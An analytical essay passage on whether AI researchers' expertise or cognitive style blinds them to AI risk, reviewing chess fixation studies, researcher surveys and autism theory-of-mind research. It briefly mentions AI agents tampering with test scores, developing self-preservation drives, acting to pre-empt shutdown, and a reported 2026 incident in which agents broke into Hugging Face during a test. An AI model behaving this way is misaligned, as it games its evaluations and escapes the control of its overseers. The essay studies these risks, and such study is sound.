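In 1942, Abraham Luchins used puzzles about water jugs to show that learning one method can keep people from seeing a simpler one. Suppose a person has jugs that hold 23, 49 and 3 litres and needs exactly 20 litres. One method is to fill the largest jug, pour off 23 litres, and then pour off 3 litres twice. A quicker one is to fill the 23-litre jug and pour off 3. Luchins first gave people five problems that they could solve with a single long method. Over 80% then kept using it when a shorter one would have worked. He next gave them a problem that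 only the short method could solve, and 64% failed, compared with 5% of people who hadn't done the first five problems. Five puzzles are too little training to make someone an expert, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether expertise has the same effect.

Merim Bilalić, Peter McLeod and Fernand Gobet tested real experts in *Inflexibility of Experts* (2008). They chose chess because its rating system measures skill precisely. In their first experiment, 34 strong players looked at a position that could be won in five moves with a "smothered mate", a queen sacrifice that all young players learn, or in three moves with a less familiar solution. The players had unlimited time and were told to find the shortest win. All six grandmasters found it, but only three of the six International Masters, two of the eleven Masters and none of the eleven Candidate Masters did.

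The researchers then moved one bishop, so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and showed the new position to the players who had failed. Every one of them found the three-move win, so they had possessed the necessary knowledge all along. Twenty-four weaker players saw only the altered position, which gives a measure of how much the familiar idea had cost the experts:

| Experts, with the smothered mate available | Found the three-move win | Weaker players, with the smothered mate removed | Found the three-move win |
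|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 50% | Class A | 63% |
| Masters | 18% | Class B | 13% |
| Candidate Masters | 0% | Class C | 0% |

The players on the right of each row are rated about 600 points, or three standard deviations, below those on the left, and would normally have no chance of beating them. In a second experiment, 36 different experts looked for the best move in four more ordinary positions. Grandmasters and International Masters together found it 92% of the time, Masters 69% and Candidate Masters 35%. These rates were again close to those of players three standard deviations weaker who weren't distracted by the familiar idea.

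Twelve strong players who saw both solutions to the first problem guessed that 59% of Candidate Masters would find the shorter one, but none had. *The mechanism of the einstellung (set) effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) tracked players' eyes and found that their first idea kept directing their attention even when they believed they were looking for alternatives. Scientific American's *Why Your First Idea Can Blind You to a Better One* quotes a player who learned that the shorter win had been on the board: "No, it is impossible". An AI researcher's sincere report of having considered the alternatives is therefore weaker evidence than it sounds.

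Some of this apparent blindness may be players stopping their search early. The Candidate Masters needed two minutes on average to find the three-move win once the smothered mate was gone, but they had looked for something better for a median of only eight seconds while it was there. A player who already has a forced win gets no sign that a shorter one exists. Bilalić and colleagues reject effort as an explanation, because the players who found the shorter win had searched no longer than those who missed it. But the successful players were mostly stronger and may have needed less time.

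The grandmasters' results are harder to reconcile with the idea that more training means more blindness. They saw the smothered mate first, as everyone else did, and then found the better move in a median of seven seconds. In a third experiment, twelve specialists in one line of play met a position where a familiar detail seemed to rule out their standard plan, although other changes had made the plan sound again. Four of the five grandmasters worked this out, and none of the other seven players did. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that more expertise is the way to avoid inflexibility.

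The researchers also tried the original smothered-mate position on several players weaker than Candidate Masters, and all of them missed the shorter win. So the familiar idea made experts perform worse than they could have, but no worse than people who knew less. For Kahn's claim to hold, experts would also have to do worse than people who know less.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, partly replicated earlier work on the effect with 17 experts and 17 novices. In a position where the familiar move was good but not the best, eight players in each group chose it. In three other positions the familiar move was a blunder, and no expert chose it. An expert's habits may therefore be most dangerous when they work fairly well, because an obvious failure prompts a second look, and a researcher whose programs have always stayed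 within their bounds has not seen such a failure.

### Knowledge that gets in the way outside its own field

Kahn's claim has better evidence when people apply their knowledge to a task it wasn't meant for. In *Negative Effects of Domain Knowledge on Creative Problem Solving*, Wiley (1997) gave 24 psychology students a word puzzle. Three words appeared on a screen one after another, and the student had to think of a fourth that formed a familiar phrase with each. For "blue", "knife" and "cottage", the answer is "cheese".

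Some of the puzzles were misleading for people who knew baseball. "Plate" followed by "broken" suggests "home", because home plate is where the batter stands. "Home" is correct if the third word is "rest", but in the misleading version the third word was "shot" and the answer was "glass". Students who knew a lot about baseball solved 15% of the misleading puzzles, while those who knew little solved 40%. Both groups solved half of the puzzles that had nothing to do with baseball, so the first group wasn't worse at word puzzles in general. The first group also gave more wrong answers related to baseball, on 31% of the misleading puzzles against 11%, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance. *Expertise as mental set* (Wiley, 1998) extended the work to three experiments.

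The effect is large, but the study is small and its "high-knowledge" students weren't experts by the standards of the chess research. Anyone who answered at least 15 of 45 questions correctly on a baseball quiz counted as high-knowledge, and the best score was 32. More fundamentally, Bilalić and colleagues don't think the result shows that experts are inflexible, because knowing about baseball doesn't make someone an expert on word puzzles.

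That seems right about expertise in general, but it is a weaker defence of AI researchers. The hypothesis is that they carry habits from building systems into a different task, foreseeing what a more capable system would pursue. If this task belongs to their field, the leading researchers should be the least prone to fixation, like the grandmasters, but if it lies outside, more knowledge could make them worse at it, as with the baseball fans. Some of the task plainly belongs to the field, such as working out what an agent's permissions allow it to do. But an engineer's experience is of little direct use in foreseeing something like emergent misalignment.

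Other studies of experts on unfamiliar tasks have had conflicting results. Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt found in 1995 that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted container. They suggested that people who carry drinks for a living think about the liquid in relation to the glass, and can't easily stop. When Ross Vasta and colleagues repeated the study in 1997 with better controls, people with more experience of handling liquids did better. In an experiment with a modified version of bridge, deep changes to the rules disrupted experts more than novices, but the experts still won more often overall.

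The accountants in a 1991 study that Wiley describes are perhaps the closest comparison to AI researchers. They read about a tax law that disqualified certain standard business deductions and were less likely than novices to apply it correctly. They were still doing tax work, but one of the rules they relied on had changed. Similarly, a researcher used to chess programs, which can't act outside the game, may expect the same of an agent with a command line.

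### From a puzzle to a career

The chess players' fixation lasted seconds or minutes, and moving one bishop ended it, whereas Agre's lasted years. The training version of the hypothesis depends on fixation more like Agre's, and the experiments alone can't show that the two kinds have the same cause.

There is an argument for connecting them. Wiley distinguishes a fixation that an experimenter creates, for instance by showing someone misleading words, from one that comes from the person's own knowledge. A break may cure the first kind, because the misleading words fade from memory. She expected a break to do little for the second, because the problem itself would bring the same knowledge back to mind. A researcher who met the question of AI's goals once a year for twenty years might then have the same first thought each time. Bilalić and colleagues also propose that the mechanism they found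 in chess explains why political experts keep their theories after failed predictions, and why scientists sometimes read new data through a theory they already hold. (The record of expert forecasters is a subject in itself.)

Work outside the laboratory gives the idea some support. The psychologist James Reason attributed many accidents to experienced operators, such as nuclear power-station controllers, who stuck to a practised routine after a malfunction had made it wrong. In another study, expert bushfire fighters made opposite predictions about how a fire would spread, depending on the problem's context. The one senior expert among them resolved the contradiction, much as the grandmasters did. These people were trying to foresee harm, which makes them a closer match to the AI case than chess players are, but AI's risks may develop over twenty years, far longer than an emergency lasts.

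Unlike someone solving a puzzle, a researcher with a twenty-year career will meet critics, students and colleagues from other fields, any of whom may point out the missed alternative. That should make a lasting blind spot less likely. But by then the researcher's reputation, salary or friendships may depend on the familiar view. If the view survives, it is hard to tell how much of that is due to attention and how much to these other reasons. Likewise, political experts who discount evidence may just dislike being wrong.

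Another difference is that chess players accept the better move once they see it, but nobody can demonstrate the correct answer about advanced AI in the same way. A researcher who hears the argument for instrumental convergence and remains unconvinced may be fixated, or may have found a weakness in it. The chess results apply only to people who never thought of the argument, and some of them had simply never come across it, as Krueger observed of his colleagues.

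A more suitable experiment would use questions about AI systems that have checkable answers. Researchers could give engineers and comparably able people from other fields a description of an agent that has to maximise a test score, and ask them to list the ways it might do so. They would tell some participants that the agent can solve the test problems honestly, and others that it can't. If engineers thought of tampering with the score only when the agent couldn't solve the problems honestly, that would be an Einstellung effect in reasoning about AI. If they thought of tampering more often than the other participants in both cases, their training would be helping them.

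If training does narrow people, breadth is the natural remedy. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn thought that the people who make fundamental inventions are almost always "either very young or very new to the field". This fits the idea that long immersion makes people less open to new ideas, but Kuhn was describing only those who succeeded. Without knowing how many newcomers tried and failed, we can't tell whether being new improved their chances. Bilalić and colleagues side with the opposing tradition, which holds that people must master a field's existing knowledge before they can produce anything both new and useful.

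A finding that the best scientists paint, write or play music more than their colleagues do would have a similar weakness. Painting might make them more imaginative, but imaginative people might also be drawn to both painting and research, or success might give scientists the money and free time to paint. Even if the arts did improve their science, a talent for finding a new theorem or drug need not extend to foreseeing how a machine could cause harm.

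Agre's experience suggests that exposure to other subjects may not be enough. He spent his year away from MIT reading whatever he could, and came back with the same difficulty. It eased only when he stopped reading philosophy as a specification for a machine. That took several more years and, by his own account, a good deal of luck.

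## What surveys show about AI researchers

Agre was one unusual man, and the chess players were solving puzzles, so neither case shows how AI researchers in general judge the risk. The fourth premise is that they misjudge it, and people who believe the hypothesis usually mean that they dismiss it. Surveys can test whether they do, and most researchers who respond don't dismiss the risk.

### How likely researchers think disaster is

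Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish in leading AI conferences and journals. Grace and colleagues describe the October 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. In one version of a question, respondents estimated how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who answered this version gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

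The project ran its next round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives the details. AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published at one of six venues in 2023, got 2,052 responses, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the extinction question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts combined this question with two similar ones, 51% of respondents gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%.

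The typical respondent sees about a one in ten chance of something like human extinction, which is too high for someone who finds the idea far-fetched. The median has doubled since 2023, but the rise is smaller than that suggests, since the mean went up by only two points. The median probably jumped because people like round numbers, so a modest shift in opinion can move the middle respondent from 5 to 10 percent. Still, unless the two samples differed in some important way, something changed researchers' minds in fourteen months, and their schooling and personalities don't change fast enough to explain it.

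Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* raised the possibility that the 2023 round was biased towards alarm. People who fear extinction have more reason than most to fill in a questionnaire about the future of AI, and with a response rate of about 10%, the resulting bias could be large. Self-selection can have a strong effect. The audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk answered nearly the same question beforehand, and their mean answer was 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure.

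AI Impacts has partly addressed concerns about response bias and question wording. Grace and colleagues checked whether some groups of researchers were more likely than others to take part in 2023, and found that most responded at similar rates. That is reassuring, although the more worried members of each group might still have been keener to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* reports that four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes produced similar answers that year. One had a median of 10% and the other three had medians of 5%, so a single loaded phrase can't have produced the result.

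A more awkward gap for the hypothesis is that the sample probably includes too few people from the companies building the most advanced systems, because those companies have been publishing less at the venues that AI Impacts draws on. They are the people the hypothesis is mostly about. (Some of their employees have issued public warnings, which are a different kind of evidence.)

It is also unclear how firmly respondents believe their own numbers. In the 2024 round, they gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, and an even chance of being able to take over every occupation by 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, and AI Impacts doesn't fully understand it either. The 10% is good evidence that most respondents don't regard extinction as absurd,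 but much weaker evidence that they have thought the matter through and arrived at 10% instead of 3% or 20%.

A decade ago, journalists often reported that real AI researchers weren't worried. Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* replied in 2015 with a list of eminent ones who took the danger seriously. It included Russell and Omohundro, the DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the most widely used textbook on reinforcement learning. It also included Alan Turing, who had expected machines to take control eventually. The blogger sought out such people, as the journalists had sought out sceptics like LeCun, so the list doesn't show how common their views were. But it refutes any version of the hypothesis on which great technical ability rules out foreseeing the danger.

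The roboticist Hans Moravec, also on the list, fits neither side. He predicted that machines would surpass people by 2050 and welcomed them as humanity's evolutionary heirs. He could easily imagine this outcome but didn't consider it a disaster. A questionnaire that measures only worry would group him with people who have never thought about it.

### What they think would go wrong

Ananya Karanam, of University College London, read and sorted thousands of answers in which AI researchers described their worries in their own words. Only 3% of the researchers were most worried about advanced AI escaping control and threatening human existence. Larger shares named malicious use (11%), misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Karanam regards this as a corrective to media hype about extinction.

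The 3% is compatible with AI Impacts' results, because a person can give eventual extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about fraud that is happening now. Many researchers may also think of extinction only when a questionnaire mentions it. That would be a mild failure of imagination, like that of the chess players who accepted the shorter win as soon as they saw it. The open answers can't show whether researchers overlook extinction or just give it lower priority.

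One set of questions in AI Impacts' 2023 survey comes closer to testing imagination. Computerworld's *AI pros are increasingly uneasy about the technology* reported that 82% of participants thought it likely that by 2043 AI would find unexpected ways to achieve goals, and 69% that it would frequently behave in ways that surprise people. Most researchers therefore already accepted the general idea behind the example of an agent that edits the file with its test score. But "unexpected" could also describe a brilliant chess move, and expecting surprises is easier than predicting what they will be.

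AI Impacts also found few confident optimists or pessimists in 2023. About two-thirds of participants thought AI that could outperform people at every task was more likely to turn out well than badly, but nearly half of these optimists gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Optimism about AI is therefore weak evidence that someone hasn't considered the worst case.

Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported in November on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models. The publication Cybernews surveyed 103 people online between 1 and 9 October, all of whom had published or contributed to papers on AI. According to Playtech's Romanian report, *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% wanted development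 to slow down, 15.7% wanted it stopped temporarily, and 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace. The first two groups add up to 54.9%, but with 103 respondents the margin of error is nearly ten points either way even for a perfectly random sample, so the true figure could be below half.

Many respondents to the same survey took the risks of AI seriously. In it, 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI capable of improving itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* also reports that over four in ten gave an AI-caused catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance, close to AI Impacts' 51%.

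But only 20.4% of them chose misalignment as the greatest danger of the next ten years, while 37.9% chose misuse by people and 28.2% chose effects on society such as concentrated power. A researcher can want a slowdown because of cyberattacks without having considered whether a machine would resist being switched off. The survey is therefore weaker evidence against the hypothesis than the headline suggests, because the hypothesis is about foreseeing goals as well as harm. However, someone who puts misuse first may have considered misalignment carefully and judged misuse more pressing.

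### Experts on AI risk are a different population

In June 2026 the research group MIT FutureTech published *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts. Its figures are easy to mistake for the views of AI researchers in general. The study used the Delphi method, with three rounds in late 2025. In each round the experts gave ratings and reasons anonymously, then saw how the others had answered and could revise their own ratings.

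The experts considered 24 kinds of risk, and each rated only the kinds they knew about. They divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each was by 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no new precautions. They gave misalignment about a 17% chance, falling to 9% if governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions. A very expensive accident that killed nobody would count as a catastrophe, so these estimates can't be compared with AI Impacts' estimates of extinction.

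The panel was also chosen for its knowledge of AI's harms. Members needed either two years in a relevant job, such as a post at an AI laboratory or a governance organisation, or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Some experts volunteered through a public form, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such volunteers may be more concerned than experts in general. The results therefore can't show whether a typical engineer underestimates the risk.

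One panellist quoted in IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* criticises the "technology-loving researcher" who "develops AI with only technology in mind". The panellist complains that this researcher ignores transparency and keeps developing systems of many interacting agents that nobody will be able to audit. This is close to the training version of the hypothesis, but it is one expert's opinion of other people, and no measurements support it.

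The study is more useful for testing whether researchers disagree because some of them don't know the arguments. Everyone who rated misalignment claimed expertise in it, and they had three rounds to read one another's reasons, but misalignment was still among the risks they disagreed about most. Saeri and colleagues point out that there is no historical record to use in estimating how often such things happen. Evidently, people who know a subject well can still disagree widely about it, so unfamiliarity can't explain all the disagreement among those who know it less well.

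### What researchers knew in Field's survey

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) measured whether respondents knew the arguments about AI risk, which the surveys above did not. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and got 111 responses. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics and 16% worked in industry. Only about 9% were AI safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme where Field did the study.

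The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The most widely accepted statement was that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, with 77% agreeing (78% in the abstract). Yet 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Since the two figures add up to 120%, at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because a person can think a danger deserves attention and also think that the people best known for warning about it exaggerate.

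Respondents who expected future AIs to be tools without goals of their own were more likely to say that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI and that the risks are overstated. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". The opposing view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", is that sufficiently advanced systems will develop drives for self-preservation and control, and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

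Field describes these as two distinct worldviews. The correlations show that the beliefs go together, but not that researchers fall into two camps. The same correlations would appear if most researchers were near the middle and leaned slightly one way or the other. The averages for the whole sample are mostly close to the middle of the scale.

The averages for each group are more informative. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

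| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

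Other researchers differ least from safety researchers on the first statement. They should differ most on it if they were less worried because they couldn't imagine a machine protecting itself. The large gaps are over whether people could switch such a machine off and whether it will exist soon enough to matter. Engineers' reasons for trusting the off switch may be good or bad, but many of them expect AIs to develop the drives that would make the switch important.

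This evidence is suggestive at best, because the groups were probably small. The safety researchers' averages all match multiples of one-seventh to two decimal places, so they probably come from only seven people. The industry averages match multiples of one-fourteenth, which is consistent with a group of fourteen.

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, with five possible answers: never heard of it, heard of it, know a little, know a fair amount, and know it well. The best-known result is about instrumental convergence, and the paper's abstract misstates it. According to the abstract, only 21% of the experts had "heard of" the term, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew it well or a fair amount. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So about 37% knew at least a little about the term, and the share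 who had heard of it must be higher, since it includes some of the 63%.

That is still a lot of people who didn't know a central idea in AI safety, and 33% were just as unfamiliar with the alignment problem. But many respondents didn't know standard machine learning terms either. 43% had never heard of, or had only heard of, empirical risk minimisation, the principle of choosing the model with the smallest average error on the training data. 41% were as unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a way of representing how variables depend on one another. AI research is divided into many specialties, and researchers commonly know little about neighbouring ones. Roman Yampolskiy, whom Field quotes, compares them with software developers, who aren't automatically experts in cybersecurity. This narrowness is real, but it is much more ordinary than an inability to imagine other minds.

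Some respondents expected AI to develop self-preservation drives without being familiar with the term "instrumental convergence". Such drives seemed likely to 51% of respondents, and 63% hardly knew the term, so at least about one in seven must be in both groups. Some of them may have worked the idea out for themselves or met it under another name, and others may have had films in mind. In Field's wording, the drives will "spontaneously emerge". That sounds more like a machine waking up than like Omohundro's robot working out that it can't win chess games while it is off, so somebody could agree with the statement and still picture the risk wrongly.

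### Whether unfamiliarity explains the lack of worry

Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated. The correlation was −0.23. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one answer that goes with variation in the other:

(−0.23)² ≈ 0.05

Familiarity with the term accounts for about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated. Knowing how familiar each respondent was would reduce the typical error in guessing their view by less than 3%, compared with guessing the average for everybody. The correlation is weak, although Field's conclusion describes the link between familiarity and concern as strong. The estimate is also imprecise. With 111 respondents, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.05 to −0.40.

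Learning the argument might make people worry, but people who already worry have more reason to read about AI safety. A third factor, such as working in AI safety, could also produce both. Safety researchers know the terms because of their jobs, and they took those jobs because they were concerned, so a handful of them could account for much of the correlation even if familiarity made no difference to anyone else. It would help to know the correlation among the academics alone.

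Field also found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning, but this result has the same difficulty. The training version of the hypothesis predicts it, because the least specialised people should be the most worried. But safety researchers would produce the same pattern if they spent their time on other subjects.

Some respondents knew the argument but did not accept it. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% still believed that future AIs will be tools without goals or drives, compared with 41% of the others. The gap was larger for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those familiar with it thought that we can always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Each familiar group had only about 25 people, so a few different answers would change the percentages noticeably.

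If ignorance of the arguments were the main cause, reading them should change people's minds. Field tested this by randomly giving each respondent one of four short texts: an excerpt from Russell explaining the alignment problem, Bill Joy's older warning about dangerous technologies, a vivid account of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a *Wired* article about AI that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

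They became slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Russell's text was the best received, but it didn't change people's views much either. Field takes this as a sign of robust worldviews. That is possible, but it doesn't fit well with Field's other suggestion that scepticism comes more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement.

The experiment may also have been too small and too brief to detect an effect. Only 87 people reached the last part of the questionnaire, about 22 for each text, and the reading took less than five minutes. Krueger knew the arguments for years before he took them seriously, so a short extract in the middle of a survey is a weak test.

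### What researchers object to

Interviews by Vael Gates are a better source for researchers' reasons. By Field's account, Gates talked to about 100 AI experts around March 2022, presented each with the standard arguments for existential risk, and asked for their views. Field transcribed 42 of the interviews, used the language model Claude to extract the main objections, and turned the nine most common points into the survey's statements. Besides the statements in the table, these included doubts about whether existing methods can produce AGI and the complaint that safety work slows progress. The list reflects objections that were common in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and depends on how Claude sorted them and Field reworded them.

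These people had just heard the arguments, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain why they were unconvinced. Other researchers may be unconvinced because they have never met the argument, or because they understand it and think it is wrong, rather than because they can't imagine the danger, as the hypothesis assumes.

Some of Field's respondents clearly disagreed with parts of the argument. One wrote that current language models have no intrinsic motivations or objectives. Another thought neural networks would never lead to AGI, and a third complained about people who extend a line on a graph and call it a prediction. All three could be mistaken, but each denied a particular premise, which is hard to do without some understanding of the argument.

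A researcher who set the risk aside because AGI was far off ought to worry more as it comes to seem closer, whereas one who can't picture the danger has no such reason to change their mind. Between the 2023 and 2024 rounds of AI Impacts' surveys, the forecast date for machines that outdo people at every task moved from 2047 to 2042, and the median risk estimate rose from 5% to 10%. This fits the idea that distance was a real reason for some researchers, but doesn't prove it, because the surveys didn't follow the same people over time.

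The objection that we can always turn the AI off is harder to classify. One engineer might raise it because the system runs on one machine, has no network access and can't copy itself. That engineer has understood the worry and answered it for that system. Another might raise it because they have never considered that a capable system could foresee the shutdown and act first. Both would tick "strongly agree". An interviewer could tell them apart by asking what a system that expected to be switched off might do about it. The second engineer might then see the problem at once, which would show that they just hadn't thought of it before. If they still insisted that a machine would have to hate or fear something before it could resist, that would be a real failure of imagination, and none of these surveys measured how often that happens.

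Researchers can also reject an argument about AI risk for reasons that might look like a lack of imagination from outside. Field uses machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt's distinction between an engineering approach to AI safety, which starts from problems in existing systems, and a philosophical one, which focuses on very advanced systems and allows thought experiments that no current system could act out. Gates found that machine-learning researchers preferred technical material written by people in their own field to more philosophical texts. Researchers with an engineering outlook could follow every step of the argument about the chess robot and still give it almost no weight, because they think clever arguments about machines nobody has built are often wrong.

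This view about evidence could well be too strict, but real incidents should change it in a way that they would not change an inability to imagine. Gates and Field questioned people before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. If Field's sceptics were waiting for evidence, those who know the details of that incident should now be less confident about the off switch.

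## Autism, imagination and the understanding of other minds

None of those surveys measured how well respondents understand other minds. In the cognitive-style version of the hypothesis, that ability matters more than what they have read, because the supposed weakness is in theory of mind. The idea that autistic people have trouble understanding other minds is about forty years old and became famous through an experiment with dolls.

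### The Sally-Anne task

In the early 1980s the psychologist Uta Frith was puzzled that autistic children could have very good rote memories but very poor social skills. In *38th Sir Frederick Bartlett Lecture*, Frith (2012) recalled that her colleague Alan Leslie suggested an explanation. To understand that John believes it is raining, a person has to think of "it is raining" as John's thought, without treating it as a fact about the weather. Leslie argued that pretend play requires the same ability. A child who gives a doll a drink from an empty toy cup has to keep the imaginary drink apart from the real cup. Autistic children did extremely poorly on a standard test of this kind of play. The theory therefore connected imagination with understanding people from the start, as the second premise does.

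Frith and Leslie tested the idea with Simon Baron-Cohen, then a PhD student, by adapting a task that two other psychologists had just published. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks the child where Sally will look for it. The right answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know Anne moved the marble. A child who answers "the box" has said where the marble is and ignored what Sally believes.

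In the results they published in 1985, 23 of 27 typically developing children passed, as did 12 of 14 children with Down syndrome, but only 4 of 20 autistic children did. The autistic children had a higher average mental age than the other groups, so a general intellectual disability didn't seem to explain their failures. A year later the same researchers asked children to put scrambled pictures in order. The autistic children did well when the pictures showed a rock rolling down a hill, but poorly when the story was about what a character believed, such as one in which a girl puts down her teddy bear to smell a flower and turns round to find it gone.

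These results grew into the claim that autistic people lack a theory of mind. Baron-Cohen called the condition "mindblindness" and wrote that it was "universal in applying to all individuals on the autistic spectrum". This conclusion is odd, because four of the first twenty autistic children tested had passed. The claim still spread widely, mostly by repetition. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, report that over three-quarters of the 500 top articles on the subject in Google Scholar asserted the claim without offering original data.

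No one expects an engineer at an AI company to fail the Sally-Anne test. The cognitive-style version of the hypothesis depends on a subtler weakness that persists in articulate adults, and psychologists have developed harder tests to look for one. In the Strange Stories task, a person hears a story in which a character tells a white lie or says something ironic, and has to explain why the character said it. In Reading the Mind in the Eyes, the person looks at photographs of eyes and picks one of four words to describe the emotion in each.

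### Attempts to repeat the findings

Gernsbacher and Yergeau collected attempts to replicate the best-known results. For two tasks, they combined the later studies into one estimate of Cohen's *d*, the difference between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individuals vary). A negative *d* means the autistic group scored lower.

The table also converts each *d* into a percentage that is easier to picture, the chance that a randomly chosen autistic participant would outscore a randomly chosen non-autistic one. The conversion assumes that scores in both groups follow bell curves of the same width. If the groups did not differ, the percentage would be 50%.

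| Task | *d* in the original studies | Autistic participant scores higher | *d* in the replications | Autistic participant scores higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering pictures about beliefs | −1.71 | 11% | −0.04 | 49% |
| Strange Stories | −1.70 | 12% | −0.23 | 44% |

The typical autistic participant was far behind in the original studies, but the two groups were nearly level in the replications. The early samples had only 10 to 21 autistic people each. Gernsbacher and Yergeau point out that reliably testing whether men weigh more than women takes more than three times as many people as some of these studies had.

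They go too far, though, in counting the Strange Stories result as no difference at all. They do so because its confidence interval, from −0.479 to 0.021, includes zero. But they used a 99.9% interval, which is much wider than the usual 95% one. Half its width is 0.25, or about 3.29 standard errors, so one standard error is about 0.076. The 95% interval is then:

−0.229 ± 1.96 × 0.076 ≈ −0.38 to −0.08

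This excludes zero, so by the ordinary standard the replications found a real but small difference. For the Sally-Anne task, Gernsbacher and Yergeau quote several teams who found no significant difference between autistic and other children, but this also falls short of showing that there is none. Small samples can cause original studies to exaggerate a difference and replications to miss a real one.

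Their objections to the tests are harder to answer. Many children who aren't autistic also fail false-belief tasks, including children who are deaf or blind, children with language impairments, and children with Down syndrome, the group that passed so easily in 1985. The tests may largely measure language ability. In some studies, vocabulary predicted children's scores better than an autism diagnosis did, and a task that involves explaining a double bluff aloud favours people who are good at spoken explanation. If a child scores low because of a small vocabulary, that score is no evidence about whether an engineer who writes papers for a living understands other minds.

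If the tests measured one underlying ability, people who did well on one should also do well on the others. Across 27 samples, the average correlation between Strange Stories and Reading the Mind in the Eyes was 0.089, so either score accounts for less than 1% of the variation in the other. The scores are also poor guides to everyday life. In a study of 395 autistic adults, Baron-Cohen and his colleagues used machine learning to look for what distinguished those who did well on a theory-of-mind task from those who did badly. They found that only language skill did, and not autistic traits or empathy.

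Other research is less favourable to autistic people. *Challenging Empathic Deficit Models of Autism Through Responses to Serious Literature* questions the usual account, but it cites studies in which autistic people were worse at recognising complex emotions and did significantly worse on several theory-of-mind tests. Simply Psychology's *Autism & Double Empathy Problem* mentions a 2025 meta-analysis which found that autistic people's difficulty with empathy lies mainly in reading others' thoughts, not in responding to their feelings. The hypothesis depends on a difficulty with reading thoughts, so this finding gives some support to its second premise.

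Tests can also miss real difficulties. *Judging meaning*, a study of autistic and non-autistic adults, found fairly subtle differences on most tests, but autistic people can do reasonably well on such tests and still have serious trouble in live conversation. Unlike in many of the studies that Gernsbacher and Yergeau list, scores predicted how much social difficulty people had. But scores on tests of grammar correlated with scores on tests of social understanding, so the researchers doubted that they had found a problem specific to theory of mind.

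The most relevant results for AI may be about goals, since the hypothesis is about failing to foresee what an AI will pursue. Gernsbacher and Yergeau list 19 studies in which autistic people understood others' intentions, goals or desires. Autistic preschool children worked out what another person was trying to do and helped. In one study, researchers secretly filmed adults in conversation and then asked them what their partner had been thinking and feeling, and the autistic adults were as accurate as the others. These studies show that a person can be autistic and good at working out what somebody wants, but Gernsbacher and Yergeau chose them to make a case, so they don't show how often autistic people do as well as others on such tests.

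My best reading of all this would be too precise if it were a number, but the outline is fairly clear.

Autistic adults are probably a little worse on average than non-autistic adults at some kinds of inference about other people's minds, but the two groups overlap so much that a diagnosis is a poor guide to any one engineer's ability.

### Misunderstanding in both directions

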